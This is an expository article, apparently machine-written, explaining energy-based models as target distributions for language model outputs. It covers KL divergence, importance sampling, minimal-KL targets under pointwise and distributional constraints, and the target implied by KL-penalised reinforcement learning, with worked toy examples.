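# Energy-based models as target distributions for language model outputs

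## What is an energy-based model, and why use one to describe desired outputs?

An energy-based model is a function that gives a non-negative score to every possibility in a set. For language models, the possibilities are texts, and a text with twice the score of another is twice as probable. The scores need not add up to one, unlike the probabilities in most common models.

Researchers use energy-based models to describe what a language model should produce. They define scores that express which texts they want and in what proportions, then train the language model to match the resulting distribution. They might want stories without insults, biographies of which half are about women, or proofs that a proof checker accepts.

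### Language models as distributions over texts

In a survey of the field, Rosenfeld (2000) defines a statistical language model as a probability distribution over all possible sentences. Smith (2017) observes in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* that the vast majority of word sequences are not good sentences, though almost any sequence is possible. This favours grading sequences by probability over sorting them into allowed and forbidden.

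Most current language models build this distribution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, a neural network computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities sum to one. Writing a for a pretrained model (the base model) and x for a whole text, the probability of the text is a product:

a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · a(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

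Models of this design are called autoregressive. *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) describes their practical advantages. Because the token probabilities sum to one at each step, the probabilities of whole texts also sum to one. Sampling tokens one at a time yields an exact sample from the distribution, and multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in an existing text gives the probability of that text.

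Autoregressive models have a weakness that the same paper calls myopia. They fix each token before generating the later ones, and they have trouble with properties of the text as a whole. Suppose someone wants only the texts that contain a certain symbol, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Checking a finished text for the symbol is easy, but computing the correct next-token probabilities is harder, because at each step they depend on how likely the symbol is to appear later. An algorithm can compute this likelihood exactly for a simple finite-state machine, but Parshakova and colleagues see no obvious way to do so for a recurrent neural network.

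### Scores in place of probabilities

An energy-based model avoids the difficulty by assigning a score P(x) ≥ 0 to each complete text x, rather than constructing the text token by token. The score can equivalently be written as P(x) = exp(−E(x)), where E(x) is called the energy, a term from physics. Low energy means high probability. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, notes that these models are also called random fields and undirected graphical models, and cites the Ising model of statistical physics as a classic example.

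To turn scores into probabilities, one divides by their sum:

Z = Σₓ P(x),  p(x) = P(x) / Z

The sum Z is the partition function, and p is the target distribution that a trained model should sample from. An autoregressive model is the special case in which Z already equals one.

In a simple example, only four texts are possible. The base model starts with "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40%, then adds a verb. To make texts about singing more likely, we multiply a(x) by a second factor that equals 3 for those texts and 1 for the rest.

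| Text x | a(x) | Second factor | P(x) | p(x) = P(x)/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he runs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| he sings | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1875 |
| she runs | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| she sings | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | Z = 1.6 | 1.0 |

The base probabilities sum to one, but the products sum to 1.6, so they are no longer normalised. We can still compute the ratio of any two target probabilities without Z, because Z cancels. For example, p(she sings)/p(he runs) = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Computing the probability of a single text requires Z, and even knowing Z does not give us a way to draw samples.

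The first word in the example shows why sampling is hard. The probability that the text opens with "she" is 0.4 under a, but 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5 under p. The second factor concerns only the verb, but it makes "she" more likely because "she" leads to singing more often than "he" does. To choose the first word correctly, a left-to-right sampler therefore needs the average of the second factor over all continuations.

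The sum over all possible texts is quick to compute when there are only four. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so the sum for each opening passage would cover about 10¹⁸⁸ texts.

An energy-based model can use almost any score that a program can compute from a finished text, and these scores are easy to combine. For example, *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) considers sentences that should be both well formed and positive in sentiment. Given one distribution for each property, a natural target is proportional to their product. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding energies, so *Mix and Match* adds weighted scores from separate existing models, such as a fluency model and a sentiment classifier. None of these models has to generate text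 from left to right.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Anyone who trains a model towards a target needs a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖a) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / a(x) )

It is the average, over texts drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the toy world, p(x)/a(x) is 1/1.6 = 0.625 for the texts about running, which hold 0.4375 of the target's probability. For the texts about singing it is 3/1.6 = 1.875, and they hold the other 0.5625. So

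KL(p‖a) = 0.4375 · ln 0.625 + 0.5625 · ln 1.875 ≈ 0.148.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Exchanging the two distributions gives KL(a‖p) ≈ 0.140, a slightly different number.

The gap between the two directions can be far larger. Suppose a trained model π (the policy, in reinforcement learning terms) always outputs "she sings". Then KL(π‖p) is ln(1/0.375), or about 0.98, but KL(p‖π) is infinite because the target sometimes produces texts to which π gives no probability. KL(p‖π), called the forward KL, therefore heavily penalizes a model for leaving out texts that the target contains. KL(π‖p), the reverse KL, penalizes omissions much less, but it becomes infinite if the model ever produces a text that the target rules out.

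### Estimating what nobody can sum

Z is out of reach as a sum over all texts. It can, however, be rewritten as an average, and averages can be estimated from samples. Let q be any distribution that is easy to sample from and that gives some probability to every text with a positive score. Then

Z = Σₓ q(x) · P(x)/q(x) = the average of P(x)/q(x) over texts drawn from q.

This is importance sampling. The distribution q is the proposal, and the ratio P(x)/q(x) is the importance weight of a sample x. When the score is a base model times a second factor, the base model is the obvious proposal, and each weight equals the second factor.

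Suppose ten draws from the toy base model contain seven texts about running and three about singing. The estimate of Z is then (7·1 + 3·3)/10 = 1.6, which is the exact value. With six about running and four about singing, it would be 1.8. The typical error is about 0.3 with ten draws and about 0.01 with ten thousand.

The same weights can be used to estimate averages under the target without sampling from it. To estimate how often texts from p mention a woman, we add up the weights of the sampled texts with "she" and divide by the total weight. If the ten draws contain two of "she runs", two of "she sings", five of "he runs" and one of "he sings", the estimate is (2·1 + 2·3)/16 = 0.5, which is again the exact value. Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. It is slightly biased for any finite number of samples, but the bias vanishes as the number grows.

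The method fails when the proposal rarely produces the texts that matter. If one base-model text in a thousand meets a requirement, a thousand draws have a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate of Z is zero. Schofield's *Fitting maximum entropy models on large sample spaces* similarly found, in experiments with whole-sentence language models, that importance sampling is feasible as long as the proposal does not too severely under-represent any linguistic feature the model has to get right.

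Deng and colleagues needed to know how accurate such estimates were because they wanted to compare their model with ordinary ones. The logarithm of an estimated Z is too low on average, so they paired it with a second estimator that errs upwards once the sample is large enough. With 100,000 samples, the two agreed closely. At the last token of a text, they could also calculate exact values by enumerating every option, and the estimates matched these well. No such check exists for earlier tokens, and the researchers caution that the estimates may still be biased even when they agree with each other.

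### Stating the target, then approximating it

This suggests splitting the work into two steps. The first is to write down P, which determines the target p, without worrying about how to sample from p. The second is to produce an autoregressive model π that comes as close to p as possible and generates text at the usual speed. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) describe the first step as relatively easy and the second as more challenging. Their paper, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, introduces the distributional policy gradient, an algorithm for the second step.

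Approximating a score differs from maximising it. In the toy world, a model that maximised its average score would output only "she sings", the text with the highest score. A model that matches the target outputs "she sings" 37.5% of the time and still produces the other three texts. Parshakova and her co-authors draw this distinction in both of their 2019 papers, arguing that the standard aim of reinforcement learning would tend to put all probability on a few sequences.

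Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, argue that separating the two tasks makes it easier to see which problems need attention. They observe that much other work on text uses energy-based models inside a neural network's training loop, where the difficulties are hard to tell apart. Suppose the trained toy model mentions a woman in 30% of its texts, and importance sampling shows that the rate under the target is 50%. Training has then fallen short, and a better algorithm or more samples may help. If the designer wanted 70%, the second factor is also wrong, and even perfect training would reach only 50%.

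Both kinds of failure appear in the experiments on global autoregressive models. Parshakova and colleagues generated random 30-bit strings that all contained a fixed pattern, and trained a small autoregressive network on 5,000 of them. The network reproduced the pattern in only 4.5% of its own strings. They then multiplied the network's probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. One feature marked the absence of the pattern, and four others were distractors. Fitting the weights to the same 5,000 strings gave the pattern feature a weight of −10.1, which cuts the score of a string without the pattern by a factor of about 24,000. The distractors received weights near zero. Finally, they trained a fresh autoregressive network on a large set of samples from this target distribution, and it produced the pattern in 95.9% of its strings.

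The result depended on the features. With only partial clues, such as half of the pattern, in place of the full pattern feature, the final network still beat the original one on small datasets but could not reach the theoretical optimum, because the target itself was flawed. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which the valid strings are those that satisfy a cryptographic test and that test is included as a feature. Fitting one weight then yields a perfect target, but no autoregressive model has a chance of learning to generate such strings, however many examples it receives.

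This success is limited evidence for the method, because the method was given a detector for the exact pattern that defined the data. The paper calls this an extreme form of prior knowledge, chosen to illustrate the technique.

### Origins

The idea of scoring a whole sentence at once is older than neural language models. In the late 1990s, the standard tool in speech recognition was the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. In *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) argued that next-word models are poorly suited to expressing properties of a whole sentence. Their model instead assigned a probability directly to the sentence and could use any computable property of it as a feature. In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999)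 tried features from a shallow grammatical parser. This work culminated in *Whole-sentence exponential language models* (Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu, 2001).

It did not replace the trigram model. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a Microsoft technical report from the same period, argued that trigrams remained standard because no known improvement was worth the extra memory and time. This criticism applied to nearly every technique then available.

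Interest revived once neural networks could serve as strong base models. The global autoregressive models of 2019 have the old exponential form, with a neural network as the base. In 2020 two related papers replaced hand-written features with a learned energy. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) found that classifiers could easily tell the output of autoregressive models from human text, though less easily when test conditions differed sharply from training. It also studied how to use the classifier's score to improve generation.

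Deng and colleagues kept the base model fixed, set P(x) = a(x)·exp(−E(x)), and learned E by training a classifier to separate human continuations from the base model's own. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this procedure makes P equal to the distribution of human text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty at each step. On a test set of news articles, the base model scored 17.6, a larger autoregressive model scored 15.7, and the energy-based model scored 14.6 with fewer parameters than the larger model. Much of that gain came from using an energy network that processed the text in both directions, since a left-to-right version scored 15.6. Human raters preferred the energy-based model's continuations to the base model's for 56% of the opening passages.

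To generate one continuation, they drew 10,000 from the base model and picked one according to the energy, without training a new autoregressive model. The method can therefore only select from what the base model already produces, and they warn that the search would be catastrophically inefficient with a poor base model.

In all these models, the scores came from a corpus of existing text, which served as the standard. Khalifa and colleagues instead derived the score from stated requirements. They chose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all those that meet the requirements.

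## Which target meets the requirements and stays closest to the pretrained model?

Many different distributions can meet the same requirements. Khalifa and colleagues point out that full compliance is trivial if quality and variety don't matter. For example, if every text must be positive, a model that always produces the same cheerful sentence complies. They exclude such solutions by choosing, among the distributions that meet the requirements, the one closest to the base model. They have no collection of ideal texts to imitate, so the base model is their only standard of fluent writing.

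### Requirements as averages

A feature φ(x) is a number that a program computes from a text x. It may be binary, such as 1 if the text mentions a woman and 0 if not, or a score from a classifier. A feature's average under a distribution is called its moment, and a requirement sets this moment to a chosen value m. For a binary feature, the moment is the share of texts with the property. Requiring a share of 1 is a pointwise constraint, because every text must have the property. Requiring a share of 0.5 is a distributional constraint, which no single text can satisfy or violate.

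Let C be the set of all distributions with the required moments. The minimal-KL target is

p = the distribution c in C with the smallest KL(c‖a).

*I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions* (Csiszár, 1975) calls this minimiser the I-projection and explains why there is at most one. If two distributions have the required averages, so does any mixture of them. KL divergence from the pretrained model *a* is strictly convex, so if two distributions tied for closest, an equal mixture of them would be closer.

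In the four-text world from the previous section, the base model mentions a woman in 40% of texts. Suppose we require 50%. The target built there to promote singing happens to meet this requirement. Multiplying the probabilities of both "she" texts by 1.5 and renormalizing also meets it, and stays much closer to the base model.

| Text x | Base model a(x) | Target built for singing | Minimal-KL target |
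|---|---|---|---|
| he runs | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4167 |
| he sings | 0.1 | 0.1875 | 0.0833 |
| she runs | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| she sings | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Share mentioning a woman | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence from a, in nats | 0 | 0.148 | 0.020 |

### The theorem

Khalifa and colleagues take the general solution from Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*. The theorem assumes a finite set of texts, a base model that gives every text some probability, and at least one distribution that meets the requirements. Under these conditions there is exactly one minimal-KL target, and it is proportional to

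P(x) = a(x) · 1[x ∈ S] · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)).

The support set S contains every text that at least one distribution in C can produce. The middle factor is 1 for texts in S and 0 for all others, so it removes texts that no compliant model could output. Each requirement has one coefficient λ. In the toy example, S contains all four texts, and λ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

The theorem also gives an equation that holds for every distribution c in C:

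KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a).

It is called the Pythagorean identity because KL divergence behaves like squared distance here. The shortest line from a point to a flat surface meets the surface at a right angle, and p is the point where they meet. For the target built for singing, the identity is 0.148 = 0.128 + 0.020.

KL(c‖p) is positive unless c equals p, so p is closer to the base model than any other compliant distribution. The identity also splits a compliant model's divergence from the base model into KL(p‖a), which the requirements make unavoidable, and KL(c‖p), which is avoidable. In the toy example, 0.128 of the 0.148 nats were avoidable.

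Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the identity in a few lines, without the usual machinery of constrained optimisation. Suppose S contains every text and some λ gives p the required moments. Writing λ·φ(x) for the sum in the exponent, we have

ln( p(x)/a(x) ) = λ·φ(x) − ln Z.

Now average both sides over texts drawn from any c in C. The left side becomes KL(c‖a) − KL(c‖p). The right side becomes λ·m − ln Z, because c has the required moments m. So

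KL(c‖a) − KL(c‖p) = λ·m − ln Z.

The right side is the same for every c in C, including p itself. When c = p, the left side is KL(p‖a), so KL(p‖a) = λ·m − ln Z. This is how far, in KL divergence, the requirements move the target from the pretrained model. Replacing the right side with KL(p‖a) gives the Pythagorean identity.

This argument assumes that a suitable λ exists. Csiszár and Shields remove the assumption by relaxing the requirements slightly towards the base model's own averages. Mixing a little of the base model into a compliant distribution then produces one that meets the relaxed requirements and gives every text some probability, so finite coefficients exist. As the relaxation shrinks to zero, the solutions approach p. The coefficients may grow without limit in the process, as they do when p has to exclude some texts. Khalifa and colleagues rely on this result in practice, since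 the exponential form without the factor for S can approximate the target as closely as they like.

A requirement can also be a minimum, such as "at least half". Mixtures of compliant distributions still comply, so there is still a single closest one, but KL(c‖a) is now at least the sum of the other two terms rather than always equal to it. If the base model is below half, its closest compliant distribution is at exactly half.

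### Requirements on every text

With only pointwise constraints, the exponential disappears. Let b(x) be 1 if a text meets all the requirements and 0 otherwise. A text with b(x) = 1 belongs to S, because a model that always produced that one text would comply. A text with b(x) = 0 does not, because a yes-or-no feature can only average 1 if every text the model produces has it. Inside S all features equal 1, so the exponential is the same constant for every text and cancels on division by Z. What remains is

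P(x) = a(x) · b(x),  Z = Σₓ a(x) · b(x).

Z is now the probability that a text drawn from the base model meets the requirements. The target probability p(x) is a(x)/Z for permitted texts and zero for the rest. For any two permitted texts x and y, p(x)/p(y) = a(x)/a(y), so a text that was twice as probable as another remains twice as probable. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this distribution the filtered model. Drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that fail gives exact samples from it, but this is slow when few texts pass.

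The cost is easy to compute, because p(x)/a(x) equals 1/Z for every text the target produces:

KL(p‖a) = −ln Z.

Khalifa and colleagues required single words of varying rarity in the output of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The words' base frequencies imply the following divergences from the pretrained model.

| Required word | Share of GPT-2 texts containing it | KL(p‖a) in nats | Base-model texts per success |
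|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.007 | 5.0 | about 140 |
| amazing | 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| Vampire | 0.00009 | 9.3 | about 11,000 |

The frequencies are rough. In a separate sample of a million GPT-2 texts, the same researchers kept 4,600 that contained "amazing", which would put the KL divergence from GPT-2 at 5.4 nats. This frequency is 4.6 times higher, but the divergence is only 1.5 nats lower because it depends on the logarithm of the frequency.

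The divergence of 6.9 nats is much larger than the 0.020 in the toy example, but it is the lowest any fully compliant model can have. We can show this by sorting all texts into those with "amazing" and those without. Csiszár and Shields prove that grouping texts in this way never increases the divergence between two distributions. The base model gives the two groups probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, while a compliant model gives them 1 and 0. The divergence between the groups is therefore ln(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9, and the divergence between the full distributions must be at least as large. This number measures how rare "amazing" was in the base model's texts, not whether the resulting texts are good.

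### Requirements on proportions

For a distributional example, Khalifa and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women, and they set a goal of 50%. Let φ(x) be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. The score a(x)·exp(λφ(x)) multiplies every biography of a woman by e^λ and leaves the others alone. The total score is then 0.074·e^λ for women and 0.926 for everyone else. For each group to make up half, the two totals must be equal:

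λ = ln(0.926/0.074) ≈ 2.53.

The multiplier e^λ is about 12.5, and Z is 0.926 + 0.926 = 1.852. After division by Z, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as probable as before, and each of the others 0.54 times as probable. The cost is

KL(p‖a) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.65 nats.

By the grouping argument, 0.65 is also the minimum for any distribution with half its biographies about women, so no such distribution is closer to the pretrained model than the target. The same calculation works for other goals.

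| Required share of women | λ | Multiplier e^λ | KL(p‖a) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% (no change) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.43 | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 2.53 | 12.5 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 3.63 | 37.5 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 4.72 | 113 | 2.03 |
| 99% | 7.12 | 1,239 | 2.52 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 2.60 |

As the goal approaches 100%, λ grows without limit, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model levels off at −ln 0.074 ≈ 2.60. In the limit, the multiplier excludes every output that doesn't meet the requirement, which is the same as imposing a pointwise constraint.

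The target changes the proportions of the two groups but keeps the base model's distribution within each group. If most of the base model's texts about women are about actresses, the same share of the target's will be. Properties correlated with gender therefore shift too. In the toy example, raising the share of women from 40% to 50% also raises the share of singing from 30% to 33.3%. A designer who wants singing to stay at 30% has to add that as a second requirement.

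### Mixed requirements and impossible ones

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, write both kinds of target as a(x)·b(x), where b(x) is a filter or an exponential. A target can also combine the two, which Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) call a hybrid specification. In their example, a model should write only about scientists, half of them women. The exact score multiplies a(x) by 1 for scientists and 0 for anyone else, then by exp(λφ(x)) for the requirement that half be women.

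The coefficient λ now depends on the share of women among the scientists in the base model's biographies. If that share were also 7.4%, λ would again be 2.53. About 1.2% of the base model's biographies were about scientists, so keeping only those gives a KL divergence from the base model of −ln 0.012 ≈ 4.42 nats. By the Pythagorean identity, the gender constraint would then add about 0.65 nats, for a total of about 5.07 nats.

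When at least one constraint is distributional, Khalifa and colleagues use exponentials for all the constraints instead of working out S, and they cap the coefficients that tend to infinity. The capped version is not an exact filter, but a moderately large coefficient brings it close to one. For the scientist requirement alone, λ = 5 would raise the share of scientists from 1.2% to 64%, and λ = 10 to 99.6%.

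Requirements on proportions can together exclude some texts entirely, even when none of them is a pointwise constraint. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues asked for 40% of biographies to be about science, 40% about art, 10% about business and 10% about sports. These shares add up to 100%, so if no biography counts towards two professions, a compliant model cannot write about any other profession. The four professions covered only about 42% of the base model's biographies, so the exact target would give zero probability to the other 58%.

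Some requirements have no solution. For example, no model can mention women in 30% of its texts and women scientists in 40%. Each possible text can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its feature values. Any distribution's moments are a weighted average of these points, so they lie within the region the points span, called the convex hull, and a goal outside it is impossible. *Bayesian Prediction under Moment Conditioning* (2025) gives the condition for finite coefficients on a finite set: the goal must lie in the interior of the region, relative to the region's own dimension. A goal on the boundary, such as mentioning scientists in 100% of texts, is achievable but excludes some texts and sends at least one coefficient to infinity.

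### Finding the coefficients from samples

With one yes-or-no feature, a line of algebra gives λ. With several overlapping features or with classifier scores, no such formula exists, and Khalifa and colleagues estimate the coefficients from samples:

1. Draw N texts x₁, …, x_N from the base model and compute their features.
2. Give each text the importance weight w_j(λ) = exp(λ·φ(x_j)), which is P(x_j)/a(x_j).
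3. Estimate the target's moments as the weighted average Σ w_j(λ)φ(x_j) / Σ w_j(λ).
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent until these estimates are close to the required values.

Step 3 uses the self-normalised importance sampling introduced in the previous section, except that the estimate is now a function of λ. The researchers sample the language model once, then reuse the texts' feature values to compute the estimate for each new λ.

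Suppose a batch of 1,000 biographies contains exactly 74 about women. The estimated share under the target is 74e^λ/(74e^λ + 926), which equals one half at λ ≈ 2.53. If the batch contained only 66, a typical sampling error, the procedure would return λ ≈ 2.65, and the true share of women under that target would be 53%.

The stopping rule can matter more than the sampling error. Khalifa and colleagues stopped once the squared distance between the estimated and required moments fell below 0.01. With a single requirement, this allows an error of up to 0.1, so a run aiming for 50% women could end with a target of only 40%.

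Importance sampling fails when the sample lacks texts with the required feature. For example, if a batch contains no texts about scientists, no value of λ makes their estimated share positive.

Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023), in *disco*, a software library for building and approximating such targets, use a slightly different objective for step 4. They minimise KL(p‖p_λ), where p_λ is the distribution for the current coefficients. Although p is still unknown at this point, only its required moments enter the gradient:

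gradient = (moments under p_λ) − (required moments).

If the current coefficient λ yields 30% women and the goal is 50%, the gradient is −0.2, so the next step raises λ. Up to a constant, this objective equals ln Z_λ − λ·m. Dymetman shows that ln Z_λ is a convex function of λ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

The library also handles models that respond to a prompt. It uses the same λ for all prompts and sets it so that the requirement is met on average across them. Half of all answers may then mention a woman even though almost none do for some prompts and almost all do for others.

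### Adding requirements one at a time

A designer who has already built a target p may want to add another requirement. They can look for the distribution closest to the base model that meets both the old requirements and the new one, or for the distribution closest to p that meets them all. Both methods give the same result, a property known as transitivity.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let c be any distribution that meets all the requirements, old and new. It meets the old ones in particular, so the Pythagorean identity applies:

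KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a).

The last term does not depend on c. Whichever c minimises KL(c‖p) therefore also minimises KL(c‖a).

In the toy example, the closest distribution with 50% women is 0.0204 nats from the pretrained model. If we then also require 30% singing, the closest distribution gives "he runs" 0.428, "he sings" 0.072, "she runs" 0.272 and "she sings" 0.228. This is 0.0029 nats from the first target. The two distances add up to 0.0233 nats, the same as the distance from the pretrained model when we impose both requirements at once.

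Khalifa and colleagues write that the existing coefficients can be reused as the first coefficients of the new target. In general they only work as a starting point, as the toy example shows. If we keep λ for women at 0.405 and tune only the coefficient for singing, the share of women falls to 48.7%. To restore it, we have to raise λ for women to 0.462 and set λ for singing to −0.175. Gradient descent on all coefficients together makes this correction automatically.

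Csiszár and Shields give a related result for changing the goal. If a designer has a target for 50% women and now wants 40%, starting from that target gives the same answer as starting from the base model, provided the first target excluded no texts. This can fail after a pointwise constraint, because reweighting cannot restore a text whose probability is zero.

Transitivity is also a reason to choose KL(c‖a) as the divergence. KL(c‖a) is an f-divergence, meaning that it averages a convex function of the ratio between two probabilities. According to Csiszár and Shields, it is the only f-divergence for which projections are transitive. With any other, the final target could depend on the order in which the designer added the requirements.

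The guarantee is weaker for the trained model. Khalifa and colleagues expect training towards the new target to go faster from a policy that approximates p than from the base model, a, because p is at least as close to the new target as a is. But a real policy only approximates p, and they say they cannot prove the advantage.

### Maximum entropy and filtered batches

The construction generalises a much older rule. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that, if all we know about a distribution is certain averages, we should choose the one with the highest entropy among those that fit. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds as little extra information as possible. Let u be the uniform distribution over a finite set of N texts, and let H(c) be the entropy of c. Then

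KL(c‖u) = ln N − H(c).

The distribution closest to uniform is therefore the one with the highest entropy, so Jaynes's rule is the special case in which the base model is uniform. This case is useless for text because a uniform distribution over token sequences produces almost nothing but gibberish. If we replace u with a pretrained model, we can apply the same reasoning but start from a distribution that already resembles language.

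The Gibbs conditioning principle, a result from probability theory described in Csiszár's *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics*, gives another reason to choose this target. If we draw large batches of biographies from the base model and discard every batch that is not half about women, the individual biographies in the remaining batches behave almost like independent draws from the minimal-KL target. In effect, a distributional constraint filters whole batches instead of filtering individual texts the way a pointwise constraint does.

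This method is impractical for generating text because the probability that a batch of n biographies is kept falls roughly as exp(−n·KL(p‖a)). For a KL divergence of 0.65 nats and a batch of 100, the probability is on the order of 10⁻²⁸. The exponential form gives the same result by reweighting individual texts.

### What "closest" leaves out

"Closest" here means having the lowest KL(c‖a). Under a pointwise constraint, the reverse divergence, KL(a‖c), is infinite for every compliant distribution, because the base model gives some probability to texts that c rules out. KL(a‖c) therefore cannot be used to distinguish a faithful filtered model from one that repeats a single permitted sentence. Dymetman points out that the divergence from any standard autoregressive model to the filtered model is infinite for the same reason, which limits the training objectives that can use the filtered model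 as their target.

With distributional constraints, it is also possible to minimise KL(a‖c) instead of the usual KL(c‖a), but the answer is generally different. *FRESH* (2026), a paper on fitting models of individual patients to aggregate data, notes that the weights are then proportional to 1/(1 + λ·φ) rather than exponential, with φ measured from its required average. For a single yes-or-no feature, both directions give the same answer. In the toy example with both requirements, they differ slightly, and "she sings" gets 0.225 under KL(a‖c) and 0.228 under KL(c‖a).

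A small KL divergence limits how much the share of texts with any given property can change. By Pinsker's inequality, which Csiszár also describes, the change is at most √(KL/2). In the toy example with only the requirement on women, the limit is 0.101, and the share of women changes by 0.1. At 0.65 nats the limit is already 0.57. For the word "amazing", at 6.9 nats, the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out, because no share can change by more than 1.

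Some evidence suggests that KL divergence is also a rough measure of how much ability a model loses in practice. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to models fine-tuned on example outputs. At similar performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models, measured on the new task. However, the paper compared trained models rather than exact minimal-KL targets.

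A target can be close to the pretrained model in KL divergence and still differ greatly in meaning, because KL depends only on the probability of each text, not on what the text says. Suppose the pretrained model writes "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" with a probability of 1% each. Moving all of the first sentence's probability to the second reverses the meaning and gives a KL divergence of 0.02 · ln 2 ≈ 0.014 nats. Moving it instead to an awkward paraphrase that the pretrained model writes once in a million texts preserves the meaning but gives a KL divergence of about 0.092 nats, more than six times as much.

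## What targets do rewards, human comparisons and answer checkers imply?

Developers usually fine-tune a language model using a reward r(x), which assigns a number to each text x, without writing down a target distribution. Training pushes the policy π towards texts with high rewards. KL-penalised RL also penalises the policy for moving away from the base model. The reward and penalty together imply a target distribution, which is one of the minimal-KL targets.

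### The target behind a KL penalty

KL-penalised RL maximises

J(π) = (average of r(x) under π) − β · KL(π‖a),

where the positive number β is the price of each nat of divergence from the base model a. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove that the policy with the highest J is also the one with the lowest KL(π‖p), for the target

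p(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The proof takes four steps:

1. By definition, KL(π‖p) is the average of ln π(x) − ln p(x) over texts drawn from π.
2. Taking the logarithm of the target gives ln p(x) = ln a(x) + r(x)/β − ln Z.
3. Substituting this into step 1, we get KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖a) − (average of r(x) under π)/β + ln Z.
4. Multiplying by −β and rearranging, we get J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖p).

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on π, so changing π raises J only if it lowers KL(π‖p). The maximum of J is β ln Z, reached only when π = p. A neural network that cannot represent p exactly maximizes J by making this reverse KL as small as it can. Reverse KL penalizes π relatively lightly for giving little probability to some outputs that are likely under p.

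We can check this in the four-text world. Let r be 1 for texts about singing and 0 for texts about running, and let β be 0.910. Then exp(1/β) is 3, so p is the target we built for singing in the first section.

| Policy π | Average reward | KL(π‖a) | J(π) | KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.140 |
| Target p | 0.563 | 0.148 | 0.428 | 0 |
| Base model with running filtered out | 1 | 1.204 | −0.096 | 0.575 |
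| Always "she sings" | 1 | 1.609 | −0.465 | 0.981 |

The last two policies get a perfect reward, but at this β their divergence penalty is so large that they score lower overall than the untrained base model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains another derivation, which uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, r(x) − β ln(π(x)/a(x)) must be the same for every text. In the toy world it is 1 − 0.910 · ln 1.875 for singing and 0 − 0.910 · ln 0.625 for running, and both equal 0.428. The reward for singing is higher by 1, but so is the penalty term β ln(π(x)/a(x)) subtracted from it.

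### What β controls

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) gives the target for a reward alongside the target for required averages. The two formulas match if the reward is the only feature and λ = 1/β. So, by the theorem on minimal-KL targets, p is the closest distribution to the base model, in KL divergence, among all those with the same average reward. Choosing β therefore amounts to choosing that average, although Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues complain that β is a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

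Among all distributions with the same average reward as p, p is the closest to the base model a. If that average reward is m, each of these distributions c has J(c) = m − β · KL(c‖a), so any distribution closer to a would have a higher J than p. That is impossible because p has the highest J of all distributions.

Lowering β raises the average reward under p, unless every text has the same reward. Each average strictly between the base model's and the maximum therefore corresponds to exactly one β, so choosing β is equivalent to choosing the average reward.

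Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the base model succeeds with probability s. The success rate under the target is

s · exp(1/β) / (s · exp(1/β) + 1 − s).

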